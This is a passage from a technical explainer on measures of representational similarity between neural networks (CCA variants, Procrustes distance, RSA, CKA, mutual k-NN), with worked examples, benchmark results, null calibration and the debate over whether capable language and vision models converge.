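Here w and v are the weights. CCA then finds the most correlated pair of sums that is uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and repeats this until the narrower model has no directions left. The usual score is the average of the correlations, although some researchers average their squares. A score of 1 means that a linear formula can recover every coordinate of the narrower model from those of the other model.

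CCA scores do not change under any invertible linear map, because the weights can undo any rotation, rescaling or stretching. CCA can also compare models of different widths. Every pair among X, Y and Z scores 1.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, used canonical correlation analysis to compare neural networks. The argument for ignoring invertible linear maps is that the next linear step in a network could undo them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, replied that training does not treat all directions alike, since gradient descent learns the directions with the largest variance first. They also pointed out that networks trained from different random weights develop similar high-variance directions, so the variance along a direction is part of what the networks have in common.

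In Llama, RMSNorm is a further reason to agree with Kornblith and colleagues. In a two-dimensional example, multiplying the second coordinate of the residual stream by 3 changes (1, 1) to (1, 3), so RMSNorm divides by 2.24 instead of 1. The same change leaves (1, 0) as it was, and RMSNorm still divides it by 0.71. Later weights can't compensate for a factor that differs from token to token, so a model with a stretched stream is generally not equivalent to the original. For attention outputs before the projection, however, the weights can compensate for any invertible map within a head, leaving the model's outputs unchanged. CCA is invariant to such maps but the other measures below aren't, so their scores for those vectors depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

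#### When CCA carries no information

The three scores of 1 in the example would be 1 whatever the models had learned. A centred column holds three numbers that sum to zero, and every such column is a weighted sum of the two columns of X. For example, a model with the unrelated rows (5, 0), (−1, 2) and (−4, −2) has a first column equal to 5 times X's first column minus X's second, and a similar formula gives its second column. Any two sets of three centred points in two dimensions have a canonical correlation of 1, unless the points in a set lie on one line.

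Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that once a model has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, no measure invariant to all invertible maps can tell one full-rank representation from another. For example, the arithmetic experiment on GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 used 3,023 problems and 4,096 coordinates, so plain CCA would give a perfect score to any two of its matrices unless some rows were linearly dependent.

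#### SVCCA and PWCCA

To limit the effect of noise, Raghu and colleagues introduced singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which keeps only the top directions needed to explain 99% of the variance in each model and then averages the canonical correlations among them. In an image classifier with a layer of 512 units, they found that 25 well-chosen directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. Rotation and overall scaling still don't change SVCCA scores. Other linear maps leave the scores unchanged only if they preserve the set of retained directions, and a strong enough stretch can push a direction below the cut-off.

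Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, kept all the directions but weighted them. Their projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA, is:

PWCCA = (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …) / (α₁ + α₂ + …), where αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum found by CCA in the first model, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is that model's j-th column. PWCCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the first model's activity. In a synthetic test with a known shared part and added noise, the plain average underestimated the shared part as the noise grew, while PWCCA barely changed.

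The weights come from only one of the two models, so swapping the models can change the score. Each weight is also computed from a sum of absolute values over that model's coordinates, and rotating the model changes those sums. A model still scores 1 against its rotated copy, because every correlation is 1, but the rotation may change its score against a third model.

### Procrustes distance

The orthogonal Procrustes distance takes the best possible rotation of one model's matrix onto the other and measures what is left over:

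d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q, and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. This form needs models of equal width. An equivalent formula works for any two widths:

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

Here ‖A‖∗ is the sum of A's singular values, the factors by which A stretches space along its main directions. In the example, the distance from X to Y is 0, and the distance from X to Z is √(4 + 20 − 2 × 8.25), or about 2.74.

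As *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) points out, this distance depends on overall scale. Doubling every entry of X gives a matrix at distance 2 from X, although the arrangement is unchanged. Because the scale of the residual stream is arbitrary, comparisons of language models need a version that first divides each matrix by its own size. The squared distance then ranges from 0 to 2. It is 0 between X and 2X, and 0.16 between X and Z.

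Researchers can also use ordinary cosine similarity if they first align the coordinates. They apply the best rotation of X onto the other matrix, take the cosine for each text and average the results. This aligned cosine similarity is 1 for X and Y and 0.97 for X and Z.

Procrustes distance has two properties that the other scores here mostly lack. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) notes that it is a true metric, so if model A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, which matters when sorting many models into groups. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the distance between suitably normalised matrices limits the average difference between simple linear readouts of the two models. A small distance therefore implies that the typical readout gives similar results in both.

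### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, doesn't align the models at all. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe a brain region or model by the distances between its responses to every pair of stimuli. These distances show which distinctions the representation emphasises. To compare two language models, a researcher lists the distance between every pair of texts in each model and correlates the two lists:

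RSA = corr(D_X, D_Y)

The lists for X and Y are identical, so their RSA score is 1. Comparing Z with either one gives 0.62 with an ordinary (Pearson) correlation and 0.87 with a rank (Spearman) correlation. An RSA score therefore means little unless the paper states which correlation it used.

The choice of distance matters more, because it determines which differences between representations affect RSA. With Euclidean distances, RSA is unaffected by rotation and overall scale but is affected by stretching some directions more than others, and it can compare models of different widths. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), the founders of RSA instead measured the similarity between two responses with Pearson correlation. Rotation can change the result of that version, because Pearson correlation subtracts the mean of each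 vector's own coordinates, and rotation can change that mean. For example, subtracting the mean from (3, 3) leaves (0, 0), but a quarter turn gives (−3, 3), whose mean is already zero, so the subtraction doesn't change it. The problem is probably small in models whose hidden-state coordinates average close to zero, but Euclidean distance avoids it.

### Linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which replaces distances with dot products. The linear version is:

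CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

There is an easier way to read the formula. XXᵀ is a table with the dot product of every two texts in the first model, and YYᵀ is the same table for the second. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, with each one treated as a single long vector. The tables for X and Z are:

| | X: text 1 | text 2 | text 3 | Z: text 1 | text 2 | text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
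| Text 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Text 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| Text 3 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −9 | 10 |

Multiplying the matching entries in the tables for X and Z and adding the products gives 50. The squared entries add up to 10 for X and 346 for Z, so their CKA is 50 / √(10 × 346), or about 0.85. Y has the same table as X, so the CKA between X and Y is 1.

CKA doesn't change when a model's representations are rotated or uniformly rescaled, but it does change when they are stretched more in some directions than in others. It works for representations of any width because the tables it compares always have one row and one column per text. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a kernel that puts more emphasis on nearby pairs and got similar results in most experiments.

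RSA is equivalent to CKA if the table of squared distances is centred by subtracting its row and column averages, according to a proof cited in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025). The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their dot product, and centring removes the lengths and leaves only the dot products. The paper also shows that CKA comes out too low when researchers record only a sample of the neurons. Researchers can read every coordinate of a downloaded language model, so this bias arises only if they keep a subset of the coordinates, for instance to save storage.

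### Mutual k-nearest neighbours

Mutual k-NN looks only at which texts lie nearest to each other. For each text, a researcher finds its k nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear on both lists:

mutual k-NN = average over texts of (number of shared neighbours) / k

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) explains that a score of 1 means every text has the same k neighbours in both models, and 0 means no text has any neighbours in common. The score rises to 1 as k approaches the number of texts, whatever the models. With three texts and k = 2, for example, every text has the other two as neighbours in any model, so the score is 1. With k = 1, texts 1 and 2 are each other's nearest neighbour in both X and Z. Text 3 is equally far from the other two in X but nearer to text 1 in Z, so the score is 1 or 0.67 depending on how the software breaks the tie.

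A related score, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct texts on the two lists. If two lists of ten share five texts, mutual k-NN is 0.5 and Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 0.33. Papers that use different scores can therefore report different numbers for the same overlap.

Rotation and overall scaling don't change mutual k-NN, and it can compare models of any widths. Stretching some directions more than others can change it by changing which texts are neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that it depends only on the order of distances, so any change that preserves the neighbour lists, even a nonlinear one, leaves it the same. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), if every text has the same neighbours in two models at every k, and there are no tied distances, then both models rank the other texts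 by distance from it in the same order.

### The question behind each score

| Measure | Question | Ignores rotation | Ignores overall scale | Ignores any invertible linear map | Accepts different widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Can a linear formula recover one model's vectors from the other's? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | Can it do so for the directions that hold most of the variance? | yes | yes | no | yes |
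| PWCCA | Can it do so for the directions most active in the first model? | not fully | yes | no | yes |
| Procrustes | How far apart are matching texts after the best rotation? | yes | if normalised | no | with the second formula |
| RSA (Euclidean) | Do the models agree on which pairs of texts are far apart? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Linear CKA | Do the models agree on the broad layout of the texts? | yes | yes | no | yes |
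| Mutual k-NN | Do texts have the same close neighbours? | yes | yes | no | yes |

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) draws two distinctions that this table combines. A measure can compare relations (which points are near which) or actual distances, and it can do so locally or across the whole set. Mutual k-NN is local and relational, while CKA is global and uses magnitudes. These two measures can give opposite answers.

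Suppose two models place eight texts along a line. In the first model, their positions are 0, 1, 3, 4, 100, 101, 103 and 104. In the second, texts 2 and 3 swap places, and so do texts 6 and 7. Every text now has a different nearest neighbour, so mutual k-NN with k = 1 is 0. CKA is still 0.999, because both models separate the first four texts from the last four.

Suppose the first model places four pairs of texts at 0 and 1, 10 and 11, 20 and 21, and 30 and 31. The second model places the same pairs, in the same order, at 10 and 11, 30 and 31, 0 and 1, and 20 and 21. Every text keeps its nearest neighbour, so mutual k-NN is 1, but CKA is almost 0.

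A claim that two models have "similar representations" could be based on a score like CKA or one like mutual k-NN. CKA would be a poor choice for studying fine distinctions, such as whether two models group the same near-synonyms. Mutual k-NN with a small k could miss broader structure, such as whether both models separate code from prose.

### Why a few directions dominate CKA

The 0.999 in the eight-text example comes from a general property of CKA. Researchers can split a representation matrix into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the texts vary along them. Each component gives every text a position, and these positions form a pattern across the texts. Let λᵢ be proportional to the variance of the first model's i-th component and μⱼ to that of the second model's j-th. Let Mᵢⱼ be the squared cosine between the two patterns. Kornblith and colleagues show that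 the mean squared canonical correlation for models with d coordinates is the plain sum of all Mᵢⱼ divided by d, while CKA is a weighted version:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ Mᵢⱼ / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

In CKA, a component with 100 times the variance of another in both models counts 10,000 times as much. If two models each have one component with variance 100 and 99 components with variance 1, and they agree perfectly on the large component but share nothing else, almost half of the variance in each model has no counterpart in the other. Their CKA is still 10,000 / 10,099, or 0.99. Their average canonical correlation is 0.01, since only one of 100 directions matches. Their squared Procrustes distance, after normalisation, is 0.995 on a scale from 0 to 2.

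Massive activations can produce such a component from a single text. Suppose 99 of 100 texts have vectors of length 50 in both models, and the remaining text has a vector of length 1,000 in both, perhaps because it ends in a full stop. If the ordinary vectors average zero and are at right angles to the long one, CKA can't fall below about 0.94, however differently the two models represent the other 99 texts. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation first, as one test of model ancestry does, reduces the influence of large coordinates. But the score then depends on the choice of coordinates, so two copies of a model that differ only by a rotation may no longer score 1.

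*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the top few principal components dominate CKA in Llama-2-7B-Chat. It compared each layer with its neighbours using CKA, then using canonical correlations among only those components. With three components, the canonical correlation curve closely followed the CKA curve, including sharp drops at layers 4 and 12, but with ten the resemblance disappeared. On another set of prompts, four components gave the best match, with a correlation of 0.788, and other models gave similar results. A CKA curve for a model with 4,096 coordinates may therefore mostly describe three or four directions.

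Kornblith and colleagues weighted by variance deliberately, because independently trained networks tend to share their high-variance components. In the second-to-last layer of their image classifiers, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of image classes. Low variance is a reasonable sign of noise in that setting. But a language model has to distinguish far more than ten things, and a direction that varies little across a particular set of texts may still determine what the model writes about some of them.

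### Testing a measure on known differences

Invariances narrow the choice of measure, but several measures ignore both rotation and scale, so researchers also need test cases where they already know something about the right answer. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random weights. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. This was true 99.3% of the time with CKA, compared with 11.1% for PWCCA, 1.4% and 10.6% for the two versions of plain CCA, and at most 15.1% for SVCCA.

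That result helped make CKA the standard choice, but it was specific to this kind of network. When the team repeated the test on small transformers for translation, all the measures did clearly better than chance, and mean squared CCA was among the best.

#### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, evaluated similarity measures on two criteria. A good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to other changes (specificity).

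One test of specificity compared BERT models, small language models that read text in both directions, trained from different random seeds. PWCCA placed the seventh layers of two such models further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did better, placing the two seventh layers closer together than layer 7 and either layer 4 or layer 10 of the same model. Procrustes distance was in between, since layers of the same model had to be four or five apart before it placed them further apart than the two seventh layers.

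The sensitivity test deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and trained a simple classifier on what remained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. A change counted as detected once it exceeded the typical distance between two random seeds. PWCCA detected the change after about 55% of the components had been deleted, when the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 75%. Procrustes distance detected it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and CKA at 97%, with accuracy at 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The small components in BERT were evidently not all noise, which limits how far the 25-direction result from image classifiers carries over.

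Both tests rely on intuitions about which changes matter. Ding and colleagues therefore also computed rank correlations between each measure's distances and actual differences in performance:

| What varied | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Classifier, question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer | Classifier, film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
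| Seed and deleted components | Classifier, film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Unusual sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Both training seeds | Antonym stress test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Both training seeds | Number stress test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Ding and colleagues found Procrustes distance more consistent than CKA and PWCCA and often close to the best, and they suggest that it could be a good basis for a new measure. Its average over the language tests is 0.580, against 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. That lead is small, so its advantage is that it has no bad weakness on the easier tests. All three measures did poorly on the last two rows.

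The 100 models in the row on unusual sentence pairs performed similarly on ordinary data, but their accuracy on the unusual pairs ranged from nearly 0 to 60%. Distances computed only from ordinary sentences still partly tracked this difference. So some of the sensitivity to random seeds that looked like a fault in the first test reflected real differences between the models.

#### The ReSi benchmark

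Ding and colleagues tested five measures. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, tested 24, on 14 network architectures and seven datasets covering text, images and graphs (networks of linked items). Their six tests ask whether a measure can:

1. track differences in accuracy between models trained from different seeds;
2. track differences in those models' individual predictions;
3. separate models trained on correct labels from models trained on partly or fully random ones;
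4. separate models that rely on an artificial clue to different degrees;
5. separate models whose training data contained different amounts of deliberate alteration;
6. give lower similarity to layers that are further apart.

The language models were BERT, its variant ALBERT, and SmolLM2-1.7B, the only one of the three that generates text as Llama does. The table gives results for BERT on film reviews. The columns for accuracy, predictions and layers are rank correlations. The other columns show how well a measure separates the groups, where 1 is perfect.

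| Measure | Accuracy | Predictions | Labels | Clue | Altered data | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Procrustes, normalised | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

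CKA ranked first overall on the language tests, eighth on images and 11th on graphs. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation, a related measure, for language models. CKA probably ranked first by avoiding very bad results, since it is not the sole winner of any column in the table. It was also poor at detecting whether BERT relied on the artificial clue, and Jaccard similarity did better. That test is close to what people want to know when they ask whether two models reach their answers in the same way.

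Preparing the data mattered as much as choosing the measure. Procrustes distance scored 0.49 at separating correct from random labels with each matrix's size normalised and 0.86 without normalisation, evidently because overall size differed between the two groups. For models from different developers, whose streams have arbitrary scales, normalising removes a difference that doesn't affect the output.

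The benchmark is more useful for comparing fine-tuned classifiers than for comparing Llama generations. Five of its tests use only the final hidden layer, and all its language models were fine-tuned to classify text.

#### Eleven models of about 7 billion parameters

In *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023), Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues studied 11 base models of about 7 billion parameters, including Llama, GPT-J, Pythia, Falcon and OPT. They ran the models on Winogrande, a set of common-sense puzzles, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. They compared the last layer's hidden state for the final prompt token, which avoids having to match tokens between different tokenisers.

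The main comparison used normalised Procrustes distance, aligned cosine similarity, Jaccard similarity and the size of the difference between the two models' tables of pairwise similarities. All four measures ignore rotation and scale, but they ranked the pairs of models differently. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.35 on Winogrande and 0.65 on HumanEval. Which models stood out as unlike the others also depended on the measure. Falcon stood out by Procrustes distance and Jaccard similarity, while GPT-J and OPT stood out by the other two.

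The choice of text mattered just as much. The average rank correlation between results on puzzles (Winogrande) and on code (HumanEval) was 0.34. By Procrustes distance, GPT-J was about as close to the other models as they were to each other on Winogrande, but clearly different on HumanEval. Differences in how much code each model saw in training may partly explain this. A difference between two Llama generations on one set of prompts therefore needs to appear under a second measure and on a second set of prompts before it counts as a general difference between the models.

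Klabunde and colleagues also point out that some scores lack a clear upper bound, so when all pairs of models score about the same, no one can tell whether the models are all alike or all different. Even bounded scores need a baseline, because unrelated vectors can score well above 0 by chance.

A high score also applies only to the inputs that produced it. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) trained two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights and had a CKA of 0.967. They then built altered images that the first network represented almost exactly like the originals, and used CKA to compare the second network's responses to the original and altered images. This score would be close to 1 if the alterations also had little effect on the second network's representations. It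 was 0.605, and 0.562 with the roles reversed. For two networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs, the ordinary CKA was slightly lower, at 0.937, but the scores on altered images were 0.934 and 0.939. The second pair therefore responded to the alterations much more similarly than the first, although the first pair had the higher CKA on ordinary images.

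## Chance similarity and the claim that capable models converge

Two models that have nothing in common can still have a linear CKA of 0.8 on 1,024 texts. This chance score depends on the measure, the number of texts and the models. It is most misleading when researchers compare models of different sizes. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, and both can raise the chance score, so models can appear to grow more alike as they improve. Since 2024, researchers have argued over how much of the evidence for this convergence remains after correcting for chance.

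### Chance scores at a single layer

Suppose the hidden states of two models are noise, each with n rows of d independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. CKA is the cosine between the two models' tables of dot products, so we can estimate it from just the typical size of the entries.

1. Each diagonal entry is a text's dot product with itself. It is a sum of d squares, so it is about d.
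2. Each off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two different texts. It averages 0, and its square averages d.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add the products. The n diagonal products contribute about nd², and the off-diagonal products cancel out on average because the models are unrelated.
4. The squared entries of either table add up to about nd² + n²d.

The cosine is therefore:

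CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

With 4,096 coordinates and 1,024 texts, the score is 4,096 / 5,120, or 0.8. With 100,000 texts it falls to 0.04. The whole score comes from the diagonals, because every text resembles itself in both models.

Width also inflates the score of models that have some real similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić consider two models whose matching coordinates have a correlation of ρ. With unlimited texts their CKA would be ρ², but with a fixed number of texts it approaches 1 as the models get wider. If ρ is 0.5, the true value is 0.25, but the same counting argument gives about 0.85 for 4,096 coordinates and 1,024 texts, barely above the 0.80 for two unrelated models.

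Mutual k-NN has a much lower chance level. If two models are unrelated, each of a text's k nearest neighbours in the first model has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k nearest neighbours in the second, where n is the number of texts. The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. It doesn't depend on the number of coordinates.

#### Effective dimension

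Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and this changes the figure for CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the exact average CKA after a random shuffle of one model's texts:

chance CKA = √(P_X P_Y) / (n − 1), where P = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Here the λs are the variances of a model's principal components on these texts. P, the participation ratio, measures effective dimension. It equals the number of components if they all have the same variance, and it is close to 1 if a single component has nearly all the variance. For the Gaussian noise above, P is about 819, which again gives a chance CKA of 0.80. For the previous section's example, with one component of variance 100 and 99 of variance 1, P is only 3.9, so the chance CKA with 1,024 texts is 0.004.

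The Gaussian figure can be far too high. For the 200 texts used in the ancestry tests described earlier, it is 0.95 at 4,096 coordinates, well above the average scores of unrelated models in those tests. The chance level can also differ between two models of equal width, so no one can work it out from the architecture alone.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that noise explains why wider models score higher. They argue that a wider model has room to store its features at nearly right angles to each other, so the features interfere less and two wide models really do agree more. In the 30 models they examined, the feature directions found by sparse autoencoders were closer to right angles in wider models, but the hidden states were not. Shuffling the texts can test part of this, because it destroys real agreement and leaves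 chance agreement. When Gröger and colleagues ran a shuffling test on pairs of vision models, the chance level rose with the combined width of the pair (a correlation of 0.88). So part of the width effect is chance, though there may also be a real gain.

### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models to compare, so they score every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs, and two 80-layer models have 6,400. Chance scores vary a little from pair to pair, so the highest of many will be higher than the highest of a few. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 4 would be about 1 standard deviation above the average, the highest of 1,024 about 3.2 and the highest of 6,400 about 3.7.

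Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their scores are not independent and the real effect is smaller than it would be if they were. Gröger and colleagues proved that, even without independence, the maximum chance score among M layer pairs exceeds the average by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where σ is the typical spread of the chance scores. They also generated noise for imaginary models of different depths. The highest CKA was clearly larger for models with 128 layers than for models with 2.

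### Null calibration

Null calibration corrects for both biases at once by measuring what the same analysis gives when the pairing of texts is meaningless. The version for a maximum over layers works as follows:

1. Compute the score to be reported, for example the highest CKA over all layer pairs.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second model's representation matrices, using the same shuffle for every layer. Row 1 of the first model now faces a random text in the second.
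3. Recompute the reported score in full, including the search for the best layer pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times, with a new shuffle each time.
5. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in order and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Rescale the real score s to (s − τ) / (1 − τ), and set it to 0 if s is below τ.

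Calibration keeps a perfect score at 1 and reduces any score that chance could easily produce to 0. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the measured score is 0.85 and the threshold is close to 0.80, so the calibrated score is 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25. For CKA with 200 shuffles, the calculation takes about 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card.

Shuffling should come before the search for the best layer pair, because calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still favours deeper models. Debiased CKA, which leaves out the diagonals of the tables, is a shortcut for a single pair of layers. Its chance level is 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.0014 for 1,024 texts.

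The shuffling method assumes that any text could have been paired with any other. If the prompts come in groups, such as ten paraphrases of each question, the shuffling has to take the groups into account. Shuffling removes only accidental agreement. If two models both separate long prompts from short ones, or English from French, this counts as real similarity, although it may not be the kind a researcher was looking for.

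### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato, who held that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms. They reasoned that images and text both come from the same world, so models that learn enough from either should arrive at similar representations. They also surveyed earlier reports of similarity between networks and discussed several pressures that could make models' representations converge.

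Their best-known evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models. They gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to the vision models and the images' captions to the language models, and treated each image and its caption as one row. Language models that predicted text better had neighbour lists more like those of the vision models, as measured by mutual k-NN with k = 10 on the highest-scoring pair of layers.

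The similarity was low in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports 0.135 for a typical pair of models, so they share between one and two of a text's ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues also tried CKA but preferred mutual k-NN because CKA showed only a weak trend. Later criticism of CKA therefore weakens the broad claim of convergence more than it weakens their main result.

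#### The test with 204 pairs

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with null calibration. They paired 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and Llama families with 17 vision models, which made 204 pairs, and used the same 1,024 images and captions. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models. (The Procrustes figures come from 48 of the pairs.)

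| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that the apparent convergence in overall layout largely disappears, while the convergence in neighbourhoods is real. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. The models agreed on which texts are neighbours but not on the distances between them, since a version of CKA that considers only nearby texts showed no similarity after calibration.

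"Largely disappears" is a little strong for ordinary CKA, where a correlation of 0.45 remains. The trend weakens, but all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance under both CKA and mutual k-NN, so the vision and language models do share some of their overall layout. The data don't convincingly show that they share more of it as they improve.

#### An objection to the calibration

*From Plato to Aristotle* argues that the calibration can itself destroy a real trend in CKA. The chance level of CKA differs between layers because their effective dimensions differ. The threshold for a maximum will be near the highest chance level of any layer pair, even if the best match occurs at a pair where the chance level is low. Suppose we compare a small and a large language model with the same vision model:

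| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest CKA over all pairs | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Chance level at that pair | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Highest chance level at any pair | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Score calibrated at the best pair only | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Score calibrated as a maximum | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The large model has the better match at its best pair of layers, but its calibrated score is lower because another layer has a high effective dimension. Mutual k-NN avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every layer.

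Something like this seems to happen in the first Llama family. Calibrating the maximum changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and the paper reports that the drop was predictable from properties of the individual models. With the layers fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction. The family has only four sizes, so neither correlation is a reliable estimate, but the reversal shows that the conclusion can depend on the choice of procedure.

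The objection doesn't seem to explain the debiased CKA result in the table above. Debiased CKA has a chance level of 0 at every layer pair, so calibration should hardly have affected its trend. Yet the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. Whether the overall layouts of vision and language models converge is still an open question.

### How local the shared neighbourhoods are

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, which can include items that are only loosely similar. If a collection has only a few pictures of vehicles, any reasonable model will list them as neighbours of a car. In a collection of millions, the vision model's nearest neighbours can be cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's can be captions about the same make of car.

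*Back into Plato's Cave* tested this by comparing the same 1,024 images and captions against increasingly large sets of candidates. For DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, mutual k-NN at k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. When k was always 1% of the number of candidates, the score stayed about the same. With a million candidates and k = 10, more capable language models no longer scored higher than less capable ones.

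*From Plato to Aristotle* objects that the fall is at least partly due to scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, which makes the comparison more demanding. This is true, but the test was meant to be more demanding, and pairs of models of the same kind, such as two OpenLLaMA models or two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Vision and language models evidently agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions that models of the same kind do agree on.

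Detailed captions narrow the gap but do not close it. On labelled photographs with generated captions of up to 500 words, the similarity between vision and language models was 83–92% of the similarity between vision models by CKA, but only 51–58% by RSA. RSA agreement peaked at 0.75 when the study kept only the top three principal components of each model, and fell to 0.55 when it kept all of them. As in the earlier examples, a high CKA mostly reflected a few large directions.

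### Newer models and noisy captions

The 2024 hypothesis predicts that later language models will be even more similar to vision models. *Back into Plato's Cave* extended the comparison to 55 language models and found that a line fitted to the older models predicts the newer models' similarity badly. On tests of science, maths, general knowledge and logic, the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average similarity. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

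The captions may be part of the reason. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3 on several sets of images. The correlation between a language model's similarity to DINOv3 and its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. Cutting those descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. Scores on the GSM8K maths problems were not significantly related to similarity. What the better models share with vision models is probably closer to knowledge about the visible world than to general ability.

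These results are compatible because newer models can fall below the old trend line while better models still tend to be more similar to vision models than worse models are.

Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats the caption as a noisy measurement of the scene. Two people describe the same picture differently, and a language model's hidden state reflects both the scene and the wording. Kutlu shows that the measured CKA is a product:

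measured CKA = CKA of the average representations × image reliability × text reliability

Each reliability is between 0 and 1, and is higher when different captions or views of the same scene have similar hidden states. Suppose model A has a true CKA of 0.50 with a vision model and a text reliability of 0.6, while model B has a true CKA of 0.45 and a text reliability of 0.8. If image reliability is 1, the measured CKA is 0.30 for A and 0.36 for B, which reverses their true order.

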